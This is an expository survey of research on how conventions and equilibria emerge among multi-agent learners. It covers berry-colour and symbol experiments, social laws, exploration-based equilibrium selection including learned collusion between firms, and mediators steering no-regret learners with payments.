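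A decade later, Sen and Airiau's *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* also had agents learn from repeated meetings with other members of a society. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, distinguish this from learning against the same player every time. An agent that keeps meeting new partners needs a habit that suits most of the population, whereas Boutilier's two agents need one that suits only each other, so a habit learned through changing partners can spread well beyond the pair that started it.

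### Berries

In most of these models, the agents choose between a few ready-made actions. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) gave their agents a much harder problem in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. They put 24 agents on a grid with 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent earned a reward of 2 for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 for a ripe berry of any other colour. It could also change the colour of an unripe berry, which took time and earned no direct reward.

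Berries ripened much faster when more of the field was the same colour, so all the agents would eat far more if the whole field were one colour, whichever colour it was. Köster and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each single-colour field is an equilibrium. An agent that replanted a few berries in its favourite colour would lose more through slower ripening than it gained, unless it liked that colour vastly more than the others. The agents could also zap each other, which removed the target for 200 of the 8,000 steps in an episode.

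Each agent had its own neural network, saw only a small area around itself and began with no knowledge of the rules. The agents learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which resembles the way people form habits. Such an agent gradually learns to repeat actions that were rewarded. It does not plan ahead or work out what others want or know, so it is far from having the common knowledge in Lewis's definition.

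Köster and colleagues first tested simpler cases. When the field started out entirely yellow, the agents learned to leave it alone, even when they had four different favourite colours among them. They made little effort to replace the yellow even when all 24 agents preferred red. An inherited convention could survive even though every member of the population preferred another.

The agents did worse when the field started with equal numbers of all five colours. If they all had the same favourite, they planted it until it covered about 58% of the field and then mostly stopped, because each did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. If they formed four equal groups with different favourites, they kept replanting each other's berries, and no colour got far ahead. A large group with a shared favourite could break the deadlock, but in some populations it failed to.

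In longer runs, 11 agents preferred red and the other three groups had 5, 4 and 4 members. At first, each group learned to plant the colour it preferred. Later the blue group, and then the yellow group, began to plant red, though a red berry was worth only half as much to them as one of their favourite colour. Red spread across much of the field even though fewer than half the agents preferred it. Total planting also fell, which suggests that the agents were undoing less of each other's work. Runs from other random starting points gave similar results.

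Besides group size, the strength of a group's preference and the brightness of a colour also affected the outcome. In a population with a group of 16 and a group of 8, the smaller group could shift the field towards its own colour if it valued that colour highly enough. With four equal groups, the colour that Köster and colleagues made brighter than the rest became the most common, so their choice of shades influenced the convention. They attribute this to the way the agents' networks add up visual input, which gives bright objects more weight. Brightness worked a little like a focal point does for people, except that the agents didn't have to think about what others would notice.

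The agents were poor at changing conventions quickly. In one test, Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks and filled the 24 places in each episode at random, so some episodes had many more agents that preferred red and others had many more that preferred blue. The agents would have gained by settling on whichever colour suited the current group, but they did not learn to do this. People who could see that the group had changed might have switched conventions.

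### Shared words and a shared direction

Newer experiments suggest a designer can affect whether a convention forms at all. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) had neural networks invent words for pictures. In each round, a speaker sent one of 100 meaningless symbols, and a listener had to work out which picture it meant. The agents took turns as speaker and listener, and a listener also learned to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol.

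In one test, Toquebiau and colleagues trained ten agents on photographs of celebrities until listeners chose correctly 95% of the time. By then, two agents shown the same scene used the same symbol 74% of the time. In a second population, half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened. These agents also reached 95% success, but they needed about 20 million interactions instead of 500,000. Two speakers shown the same scene used the same symbol only 16% of the time, so the listeners had learned to understand several different languages.

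The second population's lack of imitation could have made the comparison unfair, but adding imitation in a separate fixed-length test raised its agreement only from about 14% to 19%. Taking both roles seems to matter more, because an agent that has learned to understand a symbol can use it with someone else. With a different set of images, a population of 1,000 agents that took both roles reached 92% agreement. New agents also learned the more uniform languages faster, so a convention that has begun to spread becomes easier to pass on. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and nobody told the agents what each should mean, so the agents could have settled on any symbol for a given meaning.

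However, a convention that arises by chance may not last. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, placed 448 agents that produced a resource and 192 that only consumed it on a ring of 64 patches. Each agent learned separately whether to stay, move left or move right, and nothing in the surroundings favoured either direction. When the producers learned four times as fast as the consumers, crowds formed and travelled around the ring in every run at both settings tested. Across all the runs with travelling crowds, 96% of producers and 86% of consumers favoured the direction their crowd was moving.

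To check that this shared preference caused the movement, Zhang and Zhao averaged each agent's policy with its mirror image, which removed any bias to the left or right. Travelling crowds then disappeared from all 50 test runs at one setting and from 48 of 50 at the other. Agents in the crowds had earned less in total than agents moving at random, mainly because of the crowding.

Zhang and Zhao then trained some of these populations for up to eight times as long. The preferred direction reversed once in each run at one setting, while at the other it weakened and reversed repeatedly. A designer who stopped training at a different time could have ended up with agents that followed the opposite convention.

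## Can the author of the learning algorithm decide the outcome?

Anyone who builds all the agents can skip learning and write a convention into their programs. Shoham and Tennenholtz called such rules social laws in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). Their main example was a fleet of robots moving around a grid. If every robot keeps to the right, no two can collide head-on, and they don't need a central controller or a negotiation each time they approach each other.

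A law that prevents collisions can still be a bad one. The simplest law that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered sends every robot along the same winding route through all the points on a grid. The robots never collide, even if they can't detect each other, but on a grid 100 points wide a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach the point next to it. A second law assumes that robots can see others one step away. Under this law, robots follow a network of one-way streets and give way at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and they can plan routes close to the shortest.

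Someone still has to find such a law, and it may not suit a different fleet. The blocks between the streets are 2*m* points wide for a fleet of *m* robots, so a much larger fleet might need a new street plan. Shoham and Tennenholtz also showed that the general problem of finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast on every case as the problem grows. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, proposed restricting agents only as much as their goals require. This leaves agents as much room as possible to adapt when their abilities or aims change, without getting in each other's way.

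Fixed laws also work only if agents obey them. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) noted that a central authority could impose any restriction it liked, whatever the payoffs. It could even make both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each would earn more by defecting whatever the other did. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in that game, so simple learners would tend to abandon it. Tennenholtz (1998) added that if every agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. A designer who can't foresee the agents' circumstances, or can't enforce a rule, may do better to influence the outcome through how the agents learn.

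### Beliefs, tests and exploration

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, describe a learning rule that gives the designer this kind of influence. It extends a rule for one-off games from Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*. Each agent has a belief about how the others act in every situation, and learning proceeds in long blocks of play called epochs. Each epoch has four steps:

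1. The agents play with fixed policies and record what they observe.
2. Each agent decides at random whether to test its belief against its record.
3. An agent whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. An agent whose belief passes usually keeps it, but occasionally draws a new one anyway, which Wang and Wu call exploration.
4. Each agent adopts a policy that is close to the best reply to its current belief.

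After a passed test, an agent explores with probability

ξ^*f*(*V*).

Here *V* is the agent's value, the total reward it expects, with later rewards counting for less. The number ξ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how rare exploration is overall. The function *f* rises with *V*, and the designer can choose a different one for each agent. If *f*(*V*) is *V* and ξ is 0.01, an agent with a value of 1 explores after one passed test in a hundred. At a value of 2 it explores after one in 10,000, and at a value of 4 after one in 100 million.

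When all the beliefs are close enough to the truth, the agents are in an approximate equilibrium, since each is playing almost the best reply to what the others do. A single explorer can end this equilibrium by adopting a new belief and changing its behaviour. The other agents' tests then refute their own beliefs, and everyone keeps drawing new beliefs until these are consistent with one another again.

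The least satisfied agent, the one with the lowest *f*(*V*), is the most likely to explore and so break an equilibrium. Two agents are far less likely to explore at the same time, because their probabilities multiply. How long an equilibrium lasts therefore depends almost entirely on its least satisfied member. Once it has broken down, the agents can reach any other equilibrium without further exploration, so no equilibrium is easier to enter than another. Wang and Wu prove that as ξ shrinks, the agents spend almost all their time in the equilibria with the highest minimum *f*(*V*), which are the stochastically stable ones under this rule.

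In the stag hunt, the convention that agents adopt can depend on the learning rule. In Yang and Wu's version, hunters who hunt stag together earn 4 each, and a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other does. A hunter should hunt stag only if she is more than 75% sure that her partner will too, so hare is risk dominant. In the models of Kandori, Mailath, Rob and Young, where agents make rare errors, a large population would therefore settle on hare. Yang and Wu's rule selects stag because a single explorer can overturn either convention, and hunters who earn 4 explore less than hunters who earn 3.

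### Three conventions

Suppose two agents have to match on A, B or C. Matching on A pays 4 to the first agent and 1 to the second, matching on B pays 2 to each, and matching on C pays 1 and 4. They earn nothing if they don't match. All three conventions are equilibria. (There are also equilibria in which the agents randomise, but in each of these at least one agent earns less than 1 on average.)

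| Convention | Payoffs | Lowest value under a common rule | Values after dividing the first agent's by four | Lowest of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 2, 2 | 2 | 0.5, 2 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 1, 4 | 1 | 0.25, 4 | 0.25 |

If both agents use *f*(*V*) = *V*, the process selects B, because A and C each leave one agent with a payoff of only 1. The designer can get A by setting *f*(*V*) = *V*/4 for the first agent. That agent then explores as often as if it were earning a quarter as much, although its payoffs and the action it ranks highest don't change. Its exploration keeps disrupting B and C, and A lasts longest.

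A designer favours an agent by making it harder to satisfy. A small change can be enough when two conventions are otherwise tied. In Yang and Wu's example, two players want to go out together. The opera is worth 2 to the first player and 1 to the second, and football is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. With a common rule, the process favours neither. If the designer subtracts 0.1 from the second player's values, the lower of the two players' values is 0.9 at the opera and 1 at the football, and the process selects football.

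### Competing firms

Wang and Wu also apply their rule to repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and higher total output means a lower price. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4 units, each earns 16 and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If each produces 3, each earns 18, and their combined profit is as high as it can be. But a firm that produces 4 while its rival produces 3 earns 20.

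Firms that remember recent rounds can keep output low by punishing each other. Suppose each firm produces 3, but switches to 4 if the firms produced anything other than 3 each or 4 each in either of the last two rounds. A firm that cheats gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so a sufficiently patient firm won't cheat. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, but the firms earn only 16 a round from it. If they have the same exploration rule, they will explore more often when competing than when colluding, and over time they will mostly collude.

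Wang and Wu prove a general version of this. If the firms have long enough memories, care enough about future profits and observe each other's output accurately enough, there are learning settings under which every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. Even the firm with the lowest profit then earns more than the lowest competitive profit. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount, which is often what a monopoly would earn. Longer memories never lower the minimum value that the process selects, since the firms can ignore the extra information.

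Wang and Wu describe collusion as "inevitable" under these conditions, but rival companies' pricing programs would not normally meet them all. The firms must know how output affects profits, use the same function *f*, start and finish their epochs together, and be able to restart the market with a blank history to gather data. Still, the firms collude without being programmed to maximise their joint profit. The learning rule favours outcomes that are good for the worst-off player, and because only the firms are players, it does not take into account the customers who pay the higher price.

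### Other ways to select an equilibrium

A designer might care more about the agents' total reward than about the worst-off agent. In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) developed a framework that lets the designer choose between such aims by swapping one part of the program. One component, the critic, estimates how much reward each combination of actions would bring from the current situation onwards. Another, the actor, treats these estimates as the payoff table of a one-off game and applies the designer's chosen selection rule.

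One of the rules they used, by Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao, gives each agent a mood. A content agent nearly always repeats its last action, and a discontent agent chooses at random. The higher the reward, the more likely a discontent agent is to become content. Play settles down only when everyone is content. The outcome therefore depends on the product of the agents' chances of becoming content, which is largest where their total reward is highest. In the three-convention example, this rule would favour A and C, with a total of 5, over B, with a total of 4. Under Wang and Wu's rule, a single dissatisfied agent can upset a convention, so that rule favours B.

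Zhang and colleagues tested two rules on a stag hunt with two stages. The hunters earned 3.75 each if both chose stag in both stages, and 1 each if both chose hare. They ended up hunting hare under log-linear learning, in which agents usually choose the better reply but sometimes err, and stag under the mood rule. Each result came from 100 runs of 10,000 steps, and only the actor's rule differed. The framework requires every agent to see what the others do and to keep an estimate for every combination of their actions.

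Optimism is another way to reach the better equilibrium. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent as if its partners would always choose the actions best for that agent. In the original stag hunt, an ordinary learner whose partner acts randomly does better by hunting hare. An optimistic learner expects its partner to hunt stag, so it compares a payoff of 4 for stag with 3 for hare and chooses stag. Its partner is trained the same way and also chooses stag, so the expectation is correct.

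Christianos and colleagues' method reached the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-player, two-action games in which the players agree on the best outcome. It was also the only one of eight algorithms to solve all three of the more complex tasks they tried. But each agent has to consider every combination of its partners' actions during training, and ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions. The researchers also proposed an approximation that scales better to many agents, and it earned the second-highest rewards in their tests.

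Optimism fails when the agents disagree about which outcome is best. In the three-convention example, the first agent would choose A and the second would choose C, and both would earn nothing. Optimism also doesn't help with the two restaurants, because an optimist expects to earn 1 at either one.

The designer can also change the rewards agents learn from, which researchers call reward shaping. Unlike a payment from an outsider, this doesn't have to change what anyone actually earns. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, had agents maximise (1 − α) times their own reward plus α times their partner's. With the same stag hunt payoffs and α at one half, an agent learns from a reward of 4 when both hunt stag, 2 when both hunt hare, and 1.5 when they choose differently. Hunting stag is then better whenever the partner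 hunts stag with probability above 1/6, whereas a selfish agent needs a probability above 2/3. Two such prosocial agents that start out choosing at random would learn to hunt stag.

### When only some agents follow the rule

Wang and Wu's proof assumes that every agent tests its beliefs and explores as the designer intended. Making one agent explore more often can bring about the convention it prefers only if its partner can be moved to another choice. Suppose the second agent in the three-convention example always chooses C. The designer can still divide the first agent's values by four, but the pair will not settle on A. Whenever the first agent explores, its next test shows that its partner is still choosing C, so it has to return to C. With ξ at 0.01, it would explore after nearly a third of its passed tests and earn nothing each time it left C.

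Reward shaping can work even when it is applied to only one agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any two-player game with the structure of a stag hunt, a single agent that cares enough about its partner's reward will lead both to hunt stag. With the payoffs above, this means an α greater than 2/3. Such an agent prefers stag even when it is certain its partner will hunt hare, and the partner then learns that hunting stag brings it more reward.

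An agent like this puts more weight on its partner's reward than on its own, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in more complicated games it could learn behaviour that is bad for itself and wasteful overall. Their experiments used an α of one half. When one such prosocial agent plays with a selfish agent and both start at random, the prosocial agent moves towards stag and the selfish agent towards hare, so the outcome depends on which of them gets the other to switch first. In their simulations, making one agent prosocial was almost as effective as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed a good outcome.

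Larger groups are harder to influence. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents play the stag hunt on a network, with each agent choosing one action for all its neighbours. When four agents were connected only to the fifth, making that central agent prosocial could greatly improve the outcome. When everyone was connected to everyone else, even several prosocial agents sometimes failed to help. Several prosocial agents also sometimes failed to help in a team project whose success depended on whoever put in the least effort, where one selfish agent could hold back the rest.

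### How long selection takes

Guarantees about the long run don't say when it begins. For the three conventions, a rough calculation is possible if both agents test their beliefs in every epoch, and if each exploration leaves them equally likely to land on A, B or C. With the common rule, which selects B, the results are:

| ξ | Average time to reach B from A | Share of time spent at B |
|---|---|---|
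| **0.1** | 30 epochs | 72% |
| **0.01** | 300 epochs | 96% |
| **0.001** | 3,000 epochs | 99.6% |

Making exploration rarer keeps the agents at B for more of the time, but it also makes them slower to leave A or C. This trade-off is much worse when the conventions are nearly tied, so a small nudge that decides the outcome in theory has little effect in practice. On the same assumptions, subtracting 0.1 from the second player's values in Yang and Wu's opera and football example puts the pair at football only 61% of the time when ξ is 0.01. To raise this to 99%, the designer would have to lower ξ to about 10⁻²⁰, and a pair that started at the opera would then stay there for about 10¹⁸ epochs.

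Each epoch can also be long, because the proof requires false test results to be even rarer than exploration by all the agents at once. For the three conventions with ξ at 0.01, this means at most one error in 10¹⁸ tests. The number of rounds needed rises only slowly as the permitted error rate falls, but it can rise steeply if the agents hardly ever take some of their actions, because there is then little evidence about how others respond to those actions.

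Memory adds to the problem. If each of the two firms can produce from 0 to 12 units, there are 169 possible results in a round and 28,731 possible histories of up to two rounds. A firm needs a belief about what its rival would do after each history, and random draws would be very unlikely to produce matching beliefs in any reasonable time. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method scales poorly, especially with longer memories. Zhang and colleagues also leave open how quickly their framework reaches the selected equilibrium and how much experience the agents need.

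## Can an outside party steer learners with payments?

An outsider can change what the agents earn but can't choose their learning rule. The obvious way to encourage stag hunting is to pay for it. A hunter whose partner always hunts hare earns 2 from hares and nothing from stags, so the outsider would have to offer her more than 2. If the offer stands for both hunters, it costs the most when it succeeds, because the outsider then pays them more than 4 in total every round.

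### Promises that nobody collects

A promise can do the same job for nothing if it depends on what both hunters do. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011; first presented in 2003), in *K-Implementation*, studied an interested party who cannot change a game's rules, fine anyone or forbid anything, but whom the players trust to pay what it promises. Suppose such a party promises a stag hunter 2.1 whenever her partner hunts hare. Her earnings become:

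| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 + 2.1 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 2 |

Stag is now dominant: it is the better choice whatever the partner does. Both hunters therefore hunt stag, and the outside party pays them nothing. Similarly, two friends who always eat at Luigi's would move to Fabio's if someone promised 1.1 to anyone who ended up alone there.

Monderer and Tennenholtz call a set of promises a *k*-implementation if it leads the players to the desired outcome and costs the party at most *k* once they reach it. They assume only that players avoid an option when another never does worse and sometimes does better. The lowest possible *k* for an outcome is the sum of the most each player could gain by departing from it alone. When both hunt stag, neither could gain by switching, so the price is zero. If the party wanted one hunter to hunt stag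 and the other hare, the stag hunter could gain 2 by switching and the hare hunter could gain 1, so the price would be 3 in every round. An outcome is free exactly when it is an equilibrium, so a trusted party could replace one convention with another at no cost, at least among players who behave as assumed.

Promising large payments can give agents a reason to collude. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent with a provider to itself gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one, and agents that share a provider each get half as much. The outside party promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. This makes the fast provider dominant for the first agent and the slow one dominant for the second, so they choose different providers and the party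 pays nothing. But if the agents can make side deals, they could both choose the fast provider and divide 16, including the promised 10, instead of the total of 10 they earn by splitting up. Monderer and Tennenholtz left collusion for later work. The stag hunt promise is safer, since two hunters who arranged to collect it would earn 5.1 between them, compared with 8 from hunting stag together.

### Agents that have to learn

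Players who can reason about the payoff table will hunt stag from the first round. Learners find out which option is better by trying both, and the outside party has to pay whenever one learner hunts stag while the other still hunts hare.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, asked how much it costs an outside party to steer learners with payments. They call the outside party a mediator and assume very little about the agents beyond that they are no-regret learners. An agent's regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned over all the rounds so far. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. Many standard algorithms guarantee that total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, *T*.

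Suppose two hunters have a regret of at most 2√*T*, and the mediator promises a stag hunter 3 whenever her partner hunts hare. Hunting hare now costs a hunter 1 compared with hunting stag, whatever her partner does. Each hare hunt adds 1 to her regret against always hunting stag, which limits how often she can do it:

| Rounds | Most hare hunts by each hunter | Most each hunter collects | Average per round |
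|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 200 | 600 | 0.06 |
| **1,000,000** | 2,000 | 6,000 | 0.006 |
| **100,000,000** | 20,000 | 60,000 | 0.0006 |

The limit on the total keeps growing, but the average shrinks towards zero. A smaller promise costs less but may take longer to work. If the promise is 2.1, the most each hunter could collect over 10,000 rounds falls from 600 to 420. But when both hunt hare, each loses only 0.1 by not hunting stag, so the same regret allows up to 2,000 rounds like this instead of 200.

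### Zhang, Farina and colleagues' payment scheme

The stag hunt is an easy case because a hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium alone loses by it. In other equilibria a player may have a second option that pays exactly as well, and a learner could drift to it without any regret. The general scheme adds a small bonus to prevent this. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mediator pays each player as follows in every round:

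- nothing if she departs from the target equilibrium;
- a small amount α if everyone, including her, keeps to it;
- 1 + α if she keeps to it and someone else doesn't.

When everyone else keeps to the target, doing the same is already one of a learner's best choices, and the payment of α makes it strictly the best. When someone else departs from the target, keeping to it might lower her payoff by up to 1, but the larger payment makes up for that. Keeping to the target is therefore always better than any other choice by at least α.

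If the players' average regret is ε, they can depart from the target in at most about ε/α of the rounds, so a larger α keeps them closer to it. But the mediator also pays α in every round, which brings the average payment to about α + ε/α. This is smallest, at 2√ε, when α = √ε. If total regret over *T* rounds grows as √*T*, then ε shrinks as *T*^(−1/2). With this choice of α, both the average payment and the gap between the players' behaviour and the target shrink as *T*^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

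A fixed total budget, however large, is not enough for the mediator. Suppose a dinner together is worth 0.5 to each friend at Luigi's and 1 at Fabio's, and a mediator with a budget of 100 wants them at Fabio's. Zhang, Farina and colleagues construct learners who go to Luigi's unless the mediator's offers would make one of them want to leave. In that case, they choose a combination of restaurants that costs the mediator more than 0.5, so the budget covers fewer than 200 such rounds. They may also do other things in the first 10,000 rounds. However long they play, they go to Luigi's in all but about 10,200 rounds. They still count as no-regret learners, because a friend who went to Fabio's alone would have earned nothing.

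These learners are designed to be as hard to steer as the assumption allows. Hunters who switch to whatever has been earning more would need payments only until more than two-thirds of them hunted stag, and would then keep hunting it without payments. Zhang, Farina and colleagues leave open which learning rules a mediator could steer with a finite budget.

### Seeing only what happened

In a game with several moves, an outside mediator may see what the players did but not what they would have done in situations that never arose. If the mediator sees only this path of play, no fixed cap on the payment in a single round is high enough to steer the players in every game.

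Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove this with a stag hunt for *n* hunters. In each round, one of *n* + 1 equally likely situations arises. In *n* of them, one for each hunter, only that hunter acts, earning ½ for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. In the remaining one, the hunters choose in turn, starting with a random hunter. Each earns 1 if they all choose stag, but as soon as one chooses hare, the hunt ends and nobody earns anything. No hunter can tell which situation she is in. The best equilibrium is for everyone to choose stag, but everyone choosing hare is also an equilibrium.

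If everyone is choosing hare, the mediator could pay a hunter for choosing stag when she acts alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched to stag, because she would still act alone just as often. The mediator's only other chance to pay her comes when she goes first in the group hunt and chooses stag, and the next hunter chooses hare. She goes first in the group hunt only 1/*n* as often as she acts alone, so the payment has to exceed *n*/2 to make up for the ½ she gives up. With 100 hunters, the payment would have to exceed 50, although nobody can earn more than 1 in the game itself.

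The mediator can still succeed by raising the cap as the number of rounds grows. It pays α when everyone has kept to the target, and a much larger sum to those who kept to it when someone else didn't. The results for games with several moves are:

| What the mediator sees | Target equilibrium | Gap to the target | Average payment | Rounds needed to halve the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full strategies** | Known in advance | *T*^(−1/4) | *T*^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
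| **Full strategies** | Computed during play | *T*^(−1/6) | *T*^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| **Path of play only** | Known in advance | *T*^(−1/4) | *T*^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |

Learners may be much easier to steer in practice than these worst cases suggest. Zhang, Farina and colleagues first simulated a stag hunt from four starting points. Without payments, the learners ended up hunting hare from three of them. With payments that shrank towards zero, they hunted stag instead. The researchers then tested standard learning algorithms in a three-player poker game, a smuggling game, a small version of Battleship and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. The mediator saw only the path of play. It paid nothing for the first ten rounds of learning, then paid up to a fixed cap of one, two, four or eight times the range of the game's rewards. It steered the learners towards the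 best equilibrium in every game. Higher caps worked faster but led to larger payments.

### When the target involves chance

Payments alone can fail if the mediator wants the players to randomise. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. A third player, who makes no choice, loses 10 whenever they match. The group does best in the equilibrium where the first two each toss a coin, since they then match only half the time. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that payments whose average fades to zero can't steer all no-regret learners to this equilibrium. The learners in the proof choose an equilibrium without randomness whenever the payments allow one. They then either match or collect substantial payments for not matching. The mediator could instead design payments that rule out every such equilibrium, but this would also be expensive.

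The mediator can solve this problem by tossing the coins itself and privately advising each player which option to choose. "Follow the advice" is then a single strategy, which the mediator can reward in the same way as "hunt stag". Monderer and Tennenholtz had already used this method for players who avoid dominated options.

### Targets that are not equilibria

*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some games a mediator cannot reach its target with payments whose average shrinks toward zero, even if it also sends the players information. It has to keep paying a constant amount, which can seem to contradict the earlier results.

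Zhang, Farina and colleagues steer players to an equilibrium, while Yorulmaz and colleagues let the mediator pick any combination of actions. Their example is a game in which two players each decide whether to invest. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who invests gets *z*, plus *y* if the other also invests, where *y* is positive in good times and negative in bad times. Suppose *z* is 1, *y* is 1 in good times and −5 in bad times, the two are equally likely, and the players can't tell which they are in. If both invest, each gets 2 or −4, which averages −1. Each would rather stay out if the other invests, so investing together is not an equilibrium. By Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, keeping both players investing costs 1 per player in every round. Yorulmaz and colleagues' scheme makes investing worthwhile even in bad times, which here would take a payment of more than 4.

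Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, so an outsider who wants drivers to switch from left to right has to pay them only temporarily. If the outsider wants them to do something that each would rather avoid, given what the others do, the payments have to continue for as long as the behaviour is to last.

### When the mediator doesn't know what the agents want

To set these payments, a mediator needs to know that its target is an equilibrium, which depends on the agents' preferences. An outside mediator may not know those preferences, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that it can learn them by changing the payments and watching how the agents respond.

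Suppose a diner values Luigi's at 0.9 and Fabio's at 0.4. The mediator starts by offering her 1 to go to either. She goes to Luigi's, so the mediator slightly lowers the payment for Luigi's and raises the one for Fabio's. It makes the same adjustment after each visit, lowering the payment for the restaurant she chose and raising the other. Over time the payments average about 0.75 for Luigi's and 1.25 for Fabio's, which makes each worth 1.65 to her. The difference of 0.5 between the payments is how much she prefers Luigi's. The mediator can't discover the absolute values, since adding the same amount to both wouldn't change her choices.

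Raising the payment for Fabio's until she switches may not work quickly, because a learner's choices depend on its history. A learner that has already earned far more than any fixed choice would have earned can ignore new payments for a long time before it has any regret.

With several agents, the mediator also has to find out how each one's preferences depend on what the others do. It studies one agent at a time, sends each of the others a signal naming an action, and pays them 2 for following it. It repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. The method requires agents to have low regret separately for each signal, so that good choices under one signal can't offset poor choices under another.

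The number of rounds this takes is at most a polynomial in *M*, the number of combinations of everyone's actions, divided by the square of the permitted error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that the rounds required by any method grow at least in proportion to *M* times the number of agents. With two options each, ten agents have 1,024 combinations and a hundred agents have about 10³⁰. A mediator facing a large population would therefore need a shortcut, such as knowing that payoffs depend only on how many agents choose each option. Zhang, Chen and colleagues leave open whether a mediator could steer agents without first learning all their preferences.

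Once the mediator has estimated the agents' preferences, it works out the best outcome it can sustain, counting payments as a cost, and steers the agents there. It adds a little to each payment to cover errors in its estimates. Its average result falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks as *T*^(−1/4). The best outcome may involve paying forever if the mediator values the agents' behaviour more than the money.

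*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several moves where the mediator sees only the path of play. In simple one-move games, the mediator tests two payments for an action, one on each side of its current best guess, and keeps each in place for a long stretch under a fresh signal. If the agent takes the action at least three-quarters of the time, the payment was roughly enough to make that action the best choice. If the agent takes it at most a quarter of the time, the payment was roughly too small. Anything in between is inconclusive, but at least one of the two tests is always conclusive. Each pair of tests shrinks the range of possible values by at least a tenth. For two hunters with two options each, the bound on the number of rounds, ignoring constant factors, is 32 divided by the squared error, compared with 32,768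 divided by the squared error under Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method.

A version of this method for games with several moves lets the mediator learn the agents' preferences, compute the best equilibrium and steer the agents to it while they play. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the gap to the target shrinks as *T*^(−1/4) and the average payment as *T*^(−1/8), the same rates as for a mediator that knew the target in advance. This answers a question that Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open. The guarantee covers only agents that keep a separate memory for each signal and start afresh whenever a new one appears.

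These results depend on payments. In 2025, Yizhou Zhang, Yian Ma and Eric Mazumdar studied a leader who can influence a learning agent only through its own moves in the game. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, they showed that such a leader cannot in general learn the agent's preferences without further assumptions or details of how the agent learns. With payments, a mediator can learn the preferences of any no-regret learner.

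### When the mediator doesn't know how the agents learn

The no-regret assumption covers many learning rules, but it excludes agents that respond only to their latest experience, as people often do. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the current rewards. The mediator knows the game and has a list of learning rules the agents might be using. It can practise on simulations of every rule but gets only one attempt with the real agents.

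In one experiment, two agents played a stag hunt in which hunting stag together paid 5 each, hunting hare together paid 2 each, and a lone hare hunter earned 4. The threshold is again two-thirds. The agents learned either slowly or quickly, and the mediator didn't know which. Huang and colleagues compared a strategy designed for slow learners, one designed for fast learners, and one that updated its estimate of the agents' speed as it went along. They counted a run as a success if the agents ended up within a small margin of the best outcome after 500 steps:

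| Mediator's strategy | Success with slow learners | Total cost | Success with fast learners | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Designed for slow learners** | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| **Designed for fast learners** | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| **Updates its estimate** | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A mediator that wrongly assumed the agents learned quickly nearly always failed, while one that wrongly assumed they learned slowly paid almost 50% more than necessary. A mediator that updated its estimate of their learning speed mostly avoided both problems, but it still failed with slow learners about one time in eight.

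A second experiment had ten agents, and the mediator benefited only if all ten chose the same action. Some agents were greedy and learned more slowly when payments were high, which could prolong the payments. Each agent could be one of three types, so there were 59,049 possible combinations. Huang and colleagues' mediator chose its early payments to reveal the types and identified them almost perfectly within 30 steps. With random payments, this took more than 300 steps. Once it had identified the types, the mediator did nearly as well as one that had known them from the start.

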